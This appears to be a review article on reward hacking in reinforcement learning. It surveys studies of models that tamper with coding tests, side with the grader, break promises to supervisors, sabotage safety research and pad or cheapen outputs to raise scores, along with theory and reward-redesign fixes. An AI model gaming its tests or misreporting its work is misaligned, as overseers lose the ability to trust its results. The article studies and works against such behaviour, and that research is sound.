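A policy that passes tests by cheating may have learned only a few tricks that work in a familiar kind of task, or it may have learned something more general, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both kinds of policy earn the same reward in training but would behave differently outside it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves. For a style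 that the researchers call f, the measure is:

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users do not) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict, because in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. To test the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. For the model trained to please users, it sometimes pointed slightly towards the grader instead, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

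They then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a coding task it needed the tool to finish. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

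| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any documents. The large change came from training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty but the leadership wanted the task finished. The results were similar in a second test, on falsifying reports.

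Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about tampering, so a memorised exploit would not explain the change.

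This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader rewards. The evidence comes mostly from short coding tasks, and the evidence that this responsiveness grows during training comes from a single run of one model. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. A model that shows no gap may have failed to recall the documents.

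In other experiments, cheating transferred less widely. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks, but only slightly on another set and on text tasks. Models first trained on a written rule against gaming evaluations still learned to cheat in code, but they cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on the text tasks.

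In another 2026 experiment, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned many exploits on a varied set of coding tasks. They cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, mainly those that resembled their training or had obvious scoring. On other unfamiliar tasks, they often tried one idea and gave up. These results are compatible with those of Højmark and colleagues, whose documents told the models what the grader wanted. A model may follow a grader's known preferences without trying hard to discover unknown ones.

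### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they taught models about exploits in coding tests, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that used those tests. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals, though the training had rewarded none of this (recounted in Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). The most reliable remedy was a training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. Models trained with it still cheated, but did not become more harmful in other ways.

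Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and put hints about the exploits in the prompt. They then tested it in unrelated situations, including one where the model could gain a larger role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With a prompt that permitted cheating, models cheated but scored about the same on misbehaviour as those that had not learned to cheat.

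The model cheated and was rewarded in the same way with and without that permission, so the difference must lie in what else it learned from this. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for something it associates with wrongdoing makes it more inclined to other wrongdoing, and that giving it permission weakens the association.

Giving the model permission in advance did not reduce its misbehaviour. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permissive prompt. The model spoke more favourably of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

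Other attempts with open models have produced weaker effects. In one, the models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent and the permissive prompt did not clearly help. The experiment with many different exploits found essentially no wider misbehaviour, even when the prompt strongly condemned cheating. Its models had discovered the exploits themselves, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues, like Jose and Stastny, had told their models about the exploits. Telling a model about exploits may lead it to treat them as examples of a single forbidden activity, but the experiments also differ in their models and tasks, and none has isolated the cause.

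## Why unmeasured qualities are given up, and what limited resources have to do with it

In most of the speech, text and code cases, training raised a score while some quality that the score omitted or measured badly got worse. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Proxy | Intended quality | What the model did | Length | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seed-TTS* | WER and speaker similarity | Natural speech in the right voice | Spoke slowly and too clearly | Longer | Developers noticed it |
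| Korean call-centre voice | CER and recogniser's confidence | Natural pitch and flow | Flattened its pitch | Unknown | Blind listener votes |
| Kana reward, no KL penalty | CER on sounds | Correct, natural Japanese | Unexplained lengthening | More than doubled | Output length |
| GOAT | Probability of the token sequence | Accurate speech | Stopped too early | Shorter | Output length |
| DiffRO for emotion | Emotion classifier | Convincing emotion | Added clicks and harsh plosives | Not reported | Listening |
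| Role-play speech | Likelihood of an actor's recording | Fitting delivery | Ended lines with repeated sound | Not reported | CER and listener ratings |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L | Readable, relevant summaries | Wrote broken fragments | Not reported | Readers' ratings |
| *AffectGPT-RL* | F1 on emotion categories | Accurate labels | Listed redundant words | Longer | Reading the lists |
| WebGPT chat | Learned reward model | Helpful answers | Wrote longer answers | 100 to 230 tokens | Comparing rewards at equal length |
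| Chat with a length penalty | Reward model minus length | Brief, reliable answers | Grew overconfident and less accurate | 204 to 170 tokens | Factual questions |
| GRPO on mathematics | Correct final answer | Correct, efficient reasoning | Wrote longer wrong answers | Longer | A corrected training formula |
| Language model as judge | Judge's verdict | Correct solutions | Wrote only an opening phrase | Under 30 tokens | Collapse in length |
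| *Countdown-Code* | Passing tests | Correct mathematics | Cheated on the tests | Not reported | A separate check of the mathematics |

In every row, something other than the training score exposed the problem. Counting tokens or seconds was often enough and takes almost no effort, but it would not have revealed the clicks or the cheating on tests. The table includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are.

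### Different faults in the score

Some scores leave out a quality of the output. A transcript contains no pitch, for example, and ROUGE does not measure readability. Measuring the same thing more accurately does not add the missing quality, as the kana reward in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* illustrates.

Other scores measure the right quality but make mistakes that a policy can exploit. Developers use an emotion classifier to measure emotion and a judge to measure correctness, but clicks raised the classifier's score and empty phrases raised the judge's. A better scorer would help in these cases, at least until the policy learned to exploit its remaining mistakes.

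Wrong answers grew longer under GRPO because the training formula divided by output length, not because of either fault. Fixing this requires changing the formula.

### Why an omitted quality should get worse

A quality that nobody rewards could simply stay as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain its decline by scarcity. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot raises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. A constraint limits what is possible:

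C(s) ≤ 0

Here s lists the amounts of all the attributes, and C increases with each of them. Raising any attribute therefore uses some of a shared allowance, and lowering it frees some. Each attribute also has a minimum.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed allowance to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled. This happens because omitted attributes draw on the same allowance as those in the proxy, even if no term in the proxy opposes them.

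How bad the final state is depends on the floor of the omitted attributes. The second theorem concerns worlds in which, for any given level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing such a world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In these worlds, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not closed and bounded for some level, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to that level or better.

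Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of allowance spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

The condition holds if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if every extra unit of an attribute uses at least a fixed minimum amount of the allowance.

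They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. As the system optimises for revenue and engagement, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The highest possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, maximising it raises each to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

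### Clarity and expressiveness on one budget

The same thing can happen with speech. Suppose a voice has a budget of 10 to divide between clarity, c, and expressiveness, e:

c + e = 10

true value = √c + √e

proxy = √c

| Clarity | Expressiveness | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

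A voice that starts out expressive but unclear improves on both the proxy and the true value until it reaches the even split. From there to (10, 0), the proxy rises from 2.24 to 3.16 while the true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. The last unit of clarity adds 0.16 to the proxy and removes a full point of expressiveness. Lambert calls this pattern over-optimisation.

The loss stops at 1.31 because expressiveness cannot go below zero, so this example illustrates only the first theorem. To illustrate the second, suppose that expressiveness can become negative and that the true value is −2^(−c) − 2^(−e). At (c, e) = (5, 5) the value is −0.06, at (10, 0) it is −1.00, and at (20, −10) it is about −1,024. Each further unit taken from expressiveness nearly doubles the loss. A voice can only become so monotonous, so the bounded version probably describes speech better.

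The result fails under several changes to its assumptions. If the omitted quality cannot fall below a high minimum, the damage is limited. If it uses no resources that could raise the proxy, the robot gains nothing by lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot must hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy can rise only when true utility does. *DMOSpeech 2* came close to this arrangement. Its policy chose only the duration while the speech generator stayed fixed, and listeners preferred the resulting speech.

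People can also stop the robot or change its proxy while it is running. This does not help if the robot may destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because then the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, small steps towards whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity raise utility. At (2, 8), that means rewarding clarity, and at (5, 5) it means stopping.

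### Length as a way to buy score, and as a cost

So far the budget has been fixed. If readings can be any length, a slower delivery might increase the budget to 20. The policy could then raise clarity to 15 and leave expressiveness at 5. The proxy would rise from 2.24 to 3.87, and the true value, as written, would rise too, because the formula leaves out the listener's time. Training produced slow speech, padded chat answers and long lists of emotions in the same way, because extra length raised the score and was not penalized.

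A cap or penalty on length limits the model's space again, so any further gain in score must come from something else. The best example is the chat model that Lamparth and colleagues trained with a length penalty, which probably saved words by dropping expressions of doubt. GOAT is another example, although its formula penalized length by accident.

Both effects follow from the first theorem if brevity counts as a valued attribute. Training gives up brevity while the score omits it. Once the score includes brevity, training shortens the output by giving up other attributes that the score still omits.

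Accuracy and expression seem to compete for the same resource in speech. In both the role-play experiment and *HPRO*, transcripts became less accurate when training put more weight on expression.

Other results fit less well:

- *DLER* shortened the reasoning of two DeepSeek models with no loss of accuracy. Those models had been wasting tokens, so the limit forced no trade-off.
- The 4,000-token limit tested by Li and colleagues lowered accuracy on AIME, although accuracy was what the reward measured. The model can accommodate this. If the budget shrinks to 6 when expressiveness is already zero, clarity has to fall.
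- Their brevity penalty lowered accuracy on easy problems but not on hard ones. Scarcity would suggest the reverse. The likelier cause is the way GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.
- Both Japanese rewards left length free when there was no KL penalty, but only the kana reward more than doubled it. Free length should grow only if it buys score, and it is unknown whether it did so here.
- The policy that fooled a judge with "Thought Process:" gave up the solution itself, which was exactly what the judge was supposed to assess. It had no shortage of tokens, and nobody had charged for them.

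Scarcity therefore accounts well for slow speech and overconfident chat, but blind spots and flaws in the optimiser can do damage without it.

### When a proxy is safe to raise

A more general result requires no shared resource. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which:

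J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies, the one with the higher proxy reward never has the lower true reward. An unhackable proxy may still miss an improvement in true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more counted room, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. It loses at most 1 by neglecting the kitchen, so the true reward cannot fall.

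Random choices remove this protection. Suppose a robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 80% of the time. Its reward is 0.8 on the two-room proxy, and its true reward is 1.8. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, which is a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

The main theorem generalises this. When all policies are considered, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two such functions that rank policies differently anywhere will also disagree about some pair of policies that differ only slightly. The same restriction applies when considering only policies that score almost as well as possible, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

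Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. This does not guarantee that any particular proxy is unhackable.

Generative models choose tokens at random, so the relevant theorem is the one about random policies. It doesn't strictly cover these models, because a network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts and so cannot reach every policy. Still, the policies it can reach would avoid every disagreement between an error rate and a listener's judgement only by luck. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. They argue that preventing hacking requires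 restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it doesn't account for the size of the loss or the chance that training will find the offending policy. A proxy that counts as hackable may therefore never be hacked. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change, for example, would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable, but no one need worry about training finding that policy.

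*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base is the model before reinforcement learning and the true reward is listener ratings, the monotone Korean voice counts as hacking. The slower *Seed-TTS* voice does not, because listeners preferred it to the original. In the clarity example, training that moves from (2, 8) to (7, 3) goes past the best point, but it doesn't count as hacking because the value still rises from 4.24 to 4.38. The definition therefore detects harm relative to the starting model, but not the loss of gains made earlier in training.

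### How a trait spreads during training

None of these results predicts which of many possible exploits a policy will learn. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues address this question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) by studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures cause the change. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as measurable quantities, and they verified it on several training setups. The practical aim is to find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait.

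The earlier example of four readings illustrates selection. The covariance between duration and advantage was 0.60, which is positive because longer readings tended to have higher advantages. If an update multiplies each reading's probability by exp(0.1 × advantage) and rescales the results to add up to 1, the average duration rises from 5.10 to 5.16 seconds, an increase of about 0.1 times the covariance.

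A neural network cannot adjust each output separately, so the covariance alone does not determine the change. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a formula for the start of training:

initial change in the trait = Σ μ_k × z_k × r_k

The trait might be the logarithm of output length. Each k is a direction in which the network's probabilities can shift. z_k and r_k measure how strongly the trait and the reward vary along that direction, and μ_k measures how readily the network moves along it. A trait with a modest covariance with the reward can spread quickly if it lies in a direction where the network moves readily. The paper compares the formula to one that geneticists use to predict how a trait responds to selection.

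How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a behaviour's gain per batch as proportional to its share of the outputs multiplied by its average advantage. A trick in 1% of outputs with an advantage of 1 therefore gains as much per batch as a habit in 20% of outputs with an advantage of 0.05. The developers predicted changes during reinforcement learning more accurately when they used both quantities. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues planted a loophole, the damage depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. This proportionality does not cover DiffRO, whose gradient can promote sounds that no sample has contained.

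Selection may also favour reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that this habit is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. Suppose developers spread 1,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind can be reinforced 10 times, while a habit that works in all of them can be reinforced 1,000 times. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start.

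Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. A model can do this without gaming its score, for example when it considers faking its test results but refrains because it expects the grader to catch it. Gaming can also happen without such reasoning, as with the TTS policy that drifts towards slow speech. Meinke, a co-author of the Apollo paper, believes that current models have largely converged on reward-seeking and warns that they may misbehave wherever they expect no competent grader.

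In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the test by Højmark and colleagues on the open model Olmo 3, but found no such effect of reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had found more gaming in the later of their two versions of Olmo 3. If both results hold, training can make a model game its scores more often without making it more inclined to please its grader.

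## Redesigning the reward

Developers who discover specification gaming often start by changing the score. They can add a measure of the neglected quality and combine it with the original score, or they can replace the scorer. Adding measures has worked in some of the speech and text cases and backfired in others, partly because of how the measures were combined.

### Four ways to combine two scores

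Suppose a TTS policy reads a sentence twice. One reading is clear but flat, with a clarity score (c) of 0.98 and a liveliness score (e) of 0.30. The other is slightly less clear but lively, with scores of 0.92 and 0.80. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.9 × c + 0.1 × e

A harmonic mean with the same weights punishes a low score more heavily:

reward = 1 / (0.9 / c + 0.1 / e)

A gate pays nothing unless one score reaches a threshold, t:

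reward = e if c is at least t, and 0 otherwise

A constraint sets a target for one quality while training raises the other. To raise clarity while keeping average liveliness at 0.6 or more, the reward is:

reward = c + λ × (e − 0.6)

The multiplier λ changes during training. It rises when average liveliness is below the target and falls, though never below zero, when average liveliness is above it:

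new λ = λ + 0.1 × (0.6 − average liveliness)

| Rule | Flat reading | Lively reading | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.912 | 0.908 | Flat |
| Harmonic mean | 0.80 | 0.91 | Lively |
| Gate, clarity at least 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Lively |
| Gate, clarity at least 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | Flat |
| Constraint, λ = 0 | 0.98 | 0.92 | Flat |
| Constraint, λ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | Lively |

The weighted sum favours the flat reading by only 0.004, and raising the weight on liveliness from 0.10 to 0.11 would reverse the order. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of two this narrow lead matters as much as a wide one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, points out that a weighted sum also cannot distinguish outputs that reach the same total in different ways. With equal weights, a clear, dull reading with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets the same total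 as a mumbled, lively one with 0.5 and 0.9.

Under the constraint, λ rises by 0.03 per update if every reading is flat, and the lively reading scores higher after the fifth update. But the target applies to the average, so a policy that gives 60% lively readings and 40% flat ones meets it exactly, and many listeners would still hear a monotone.

### Weights and gates in training

A reward often still matters when its weight is small. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The second was much easier to earn. Under GRPO, halving the length reward's weight changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by less than half a percentage point. The share changed clearly only when the weight was cut to a quarter of its original value.

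They then gated the length reward, giving it only for correct answers. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With their own variant, which standardises each reward separately within the group before summing the rewards, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules by training Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and a second for answers under 200 tokens. In another experiment, the second reward went to any answer that was a negative number, to imitate a flaw in a grader. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

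| Rule | Solved, brevity reward (%) | Average tokens | Solved, negative-number reward (%) | Negative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 | 63.4 | 3.9 |
| Equal sum | 22.0 | 9 | 4.1 | 100.0 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 | 61.6 | 4.1 |
| Lower of the two scores | 21.9 | 9 | 5.1 | 76.1 |
| Constraint with multiplier | 22.2 | 9 | 4.0 | 91.9 |
| Gate | 58.1 | 175 | 63.2 | 4.1 |

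In the brevity experiment, every rule except the gate reduced the answers to nine-token guesses. The weighted sum fails on questions where all the samples are wrong, because their rewards then differ only in brevity. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the short wrong answer the same advantage whether the weight on brevity is 0.1 or 0.001. The weighted sum resisted the negative-number reward in this model, but not in a smaller one.

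The gate's formula is:

reward = correctness × (1 + brevity) / 2

One reward gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short correct one. Using the lower of the correctness and brevity scores instead gives 0 for both wrong answers and long correct ones. The untrained model almost never gave short correct answers, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to get any reward. A harmonic mean of two pass-or-fail scores gives the same rewards as the lower score, so it should fail in the same way.

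Redesigning the reward has also failed with graded scores. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* used the harmonic mean of two scores, one for pronunciation and one for resemblance to the experts' delivery, to keep the policy from improving one while worsening the other. Older listeners' average rating nonetheless fell from 3.55 before reinforcement learning to 2.70 after it, and pronunciation errors rose. The reward model gave higher scores to drawn-out speech, which no method of averaging could correct.

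A gate has a similar weakness because it relies on the score that controls it. If a judge accepts "Thought Process:" as a correct answer, a gate on its verdict will also reward that phrase for being brief. Li, Woo and colleagues choose the controlling score by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. This method chose correctness every time, but they acknowledge that a small change does not prove a reward matches what people want.

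*CONCUR* (2026) describes a softer gate for graded tasks such as writing. If the main score is below one half, no gated secondary score can exceed the main score. GR3 similarly prevents a worthless answer from earning reward just for being short, because it multiplies the chat reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer.

### Constraints after 2023

The constraint in that comparison was adapted from a method developed in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) for rewards that are useful only up to a point. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with a person's, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate evaluation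 score improved up to a turning point, which they call the proxy point, and then declined.

Their best method trains the policy to reach both proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model:

objective = closeness to original + μ₁ × (r₁ − θ₁) + μ₂ × (r₂ − θ₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards, θ₁ and θ₂ the proxy points, and μ₁ and μ₂ adjustable multipliers. A multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it exceeds its proxy point. This method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

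Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method needs a fairly accurate estimate of where each reward stops being useful. Making that estimate requires some access to the true measure. In this experiment, an average of other automatic text measures stood in for human ratings, so the result demonstrates the method but is not evidence that people preferred the replies. The method's collapse in the later comparison does not contradict the earlier success, because the tasks and the form of the constraint were different.

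Later work has adapted constraints to newer training methods. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), the multiplier on a language model's harmfulness rose while harmfulness was above its limit and fell afterwards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule in GRPO, and *AP-GRPO* (2026) uses an adaptive multiplier for reconstructing impaired speech.

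GRPO can cancel the multiplier, as *Safety as a Budget* (2026) explains. If the multiplier changes a group's rewards from 0 and 1 to 0 and 5, dividing by the standard deviation still gives advantages of −1 and +1. One solution is to standardise each reward before applying the multiplier. Another is to drop the division, as *Safety as a Budget* does. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which assigns a separate multiplier to each spending budget, also drops it.

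Dropping the division has its own risks. When Liu, Dong and colleagues dropped it while training a small model to call software tools, the model never learned the required output format. With ordinary GRPO, it produced the right format 76% of the time.

### A penalty for known exploits

A constraint can also target particular exploits. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. An agent can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or hide dirt under a rug. The proxy reward counts the squares that look clean to a sensor, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. After training on the proxy, the agent covered two patches and delivered none.

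Osei then defined a penalty of 1 for each patch covered, plus 1 if the agent is still carrying dirt when time runs out, and subtracted twice this penalty from the reward throughout training. With this penalty, the new agent covered no patches. It delivered two of the four but was still carrying a third when time ran out.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance slipped back towards that of the first agent. Both agents also trained on a single layout.

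The bound comes from simple accounting. In this grid, the agent must have covered, delivered or kept every patch that no longer looks dirty. Over any episode, therefore:

patches no longer visible = patches delivered + cost

For the second agent, this is 3 = 2 + 1. If a hard limit kept the cost at or below K, the agent would have to deliver, in every episode, at least the number of patches no longer visible minus K. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train an agent under such a limit. The penalty in the experiment only discourages the exploits.

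The guarantee depends on the list of exploits being complete. If the agent could also turn the sensor to the wall, all four patches would disappear from view with no deliveries and no penalty, and the equation would no longer hold. Osei could list every way of removing dirt from view because the grid allows only six actions, but warns that the result may not carry over to settings where outcomes are harder to separate.

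A speech model can make too many sounds for anyone to list all those that an emotion classifier might score highly. A penalty on mouth clicks would limit them, but the policy could still repeat sounds or find an exploit that nobody has heard yet.

### Several scorers with the same blind spot

Developers can also improve the scorer itself, as with the emotion classifier that became more robust after further training. Another common approach is to average several reward models or judges, in the hope that an output that fools one will not fool the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of this approach. Averaging cancels errors that differ between scorers but not errors that they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of scorers:

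effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

J is the number of scorers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four scorers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. The four real scorers that Afrin and Shihab tested were worth about 1.5. This may be an underestimate, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four scorers.

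Ensembles still helped somewhat. When five scorers together chose among 32 attempts at school mathematics problems, the chosen answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than when each scorer chose alone. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The attempts came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the gain could differ for a stronger model.

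Choosing among 32 samples also puts much less pressure on a scorer than thousands of training updates do. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on mathematics improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models brings the policy closer to the ideal one, but that adding models with a shared bias brings it closer to the policy that maximizes the biased score.

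In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced such a bias from judges to a trained model. Their policies answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. The judges did not see the correct answers, and the researchers made them strict so that the policies would learn to admit uncertainty.

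A Llama model had correctly answered twelve training questions about capitals of former states, but one judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known, including that of the Ottoman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of these refused capitals correctly. The model had learned that refusing earns more reward on this kind of question. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate were similar to those of a model trained with equally strict but random rejections.

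Using several judges did not help. Judges from four developers tended to reject the same correct answers, and a majority vote of five judges still led policies to refuse between 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. A cheaper reward prevented most of these refusals. Yue and Vance sampled the untrained model 32 times per question and rewarded the answer that at least 20 samples agreed on, or "I don't know" if there was no such answer. Policies trained this way refused only about 10% of the former capitals, and their overall results were close to those of policies trained with an answer key.

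### Independent checks and human listeners

The judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge in the ensemble overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores look just as they would if those answers were better. Detecting the error requires a measurement from outside the ensemble.

A held-out scorer, which training never uses, can provide an independent check. The second kana recogniser did this for Japanese pronunciation, as did a separate check of the mathematics in *Countdown-Code*. These checks work best when the answer is objective. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out reward models had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, responses that scored higher with one model tended to score lower with the other, so the choice of scorer could determine whether training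 appeared to have worked. A held-out scorer also becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between versions of a policy, since they may choose a version that benefits from the scorer's mistakes.

Where no automatic measure exists, as with natural pitch and flow, people have to compare the outputs. Listeners exposed the monotone Korean voice in blind votes, and a few hundred human choices between pairs of readings were enough to train a better one with DPO. But human judgement is expensive, and the right people may be hard to recruit. The developers of the voice for older adults note that such listeners tire quickly during repeated tests, so they trained on recordings by healthcare professionals and asked older adults only to rate the finished voices.

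### Whether every added term can be gamed

Any term that developers add to a reward is another proxy that the policy may learn to game. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports this objection to adding terms, but a hackable score may never be hacked, so testing the objection requires evidence of what happened when developers added them.

Some additions to the reward created new problems. Adding speaker similarity to the Korean voice's reward led to speech that did not stop. With a length term, a medical model learned to repeat phrases, and a length penalty made a chat model overconfident. The brevity reward in *Multi-Reward Hacking* led a model to replace worked solutions with guesses.

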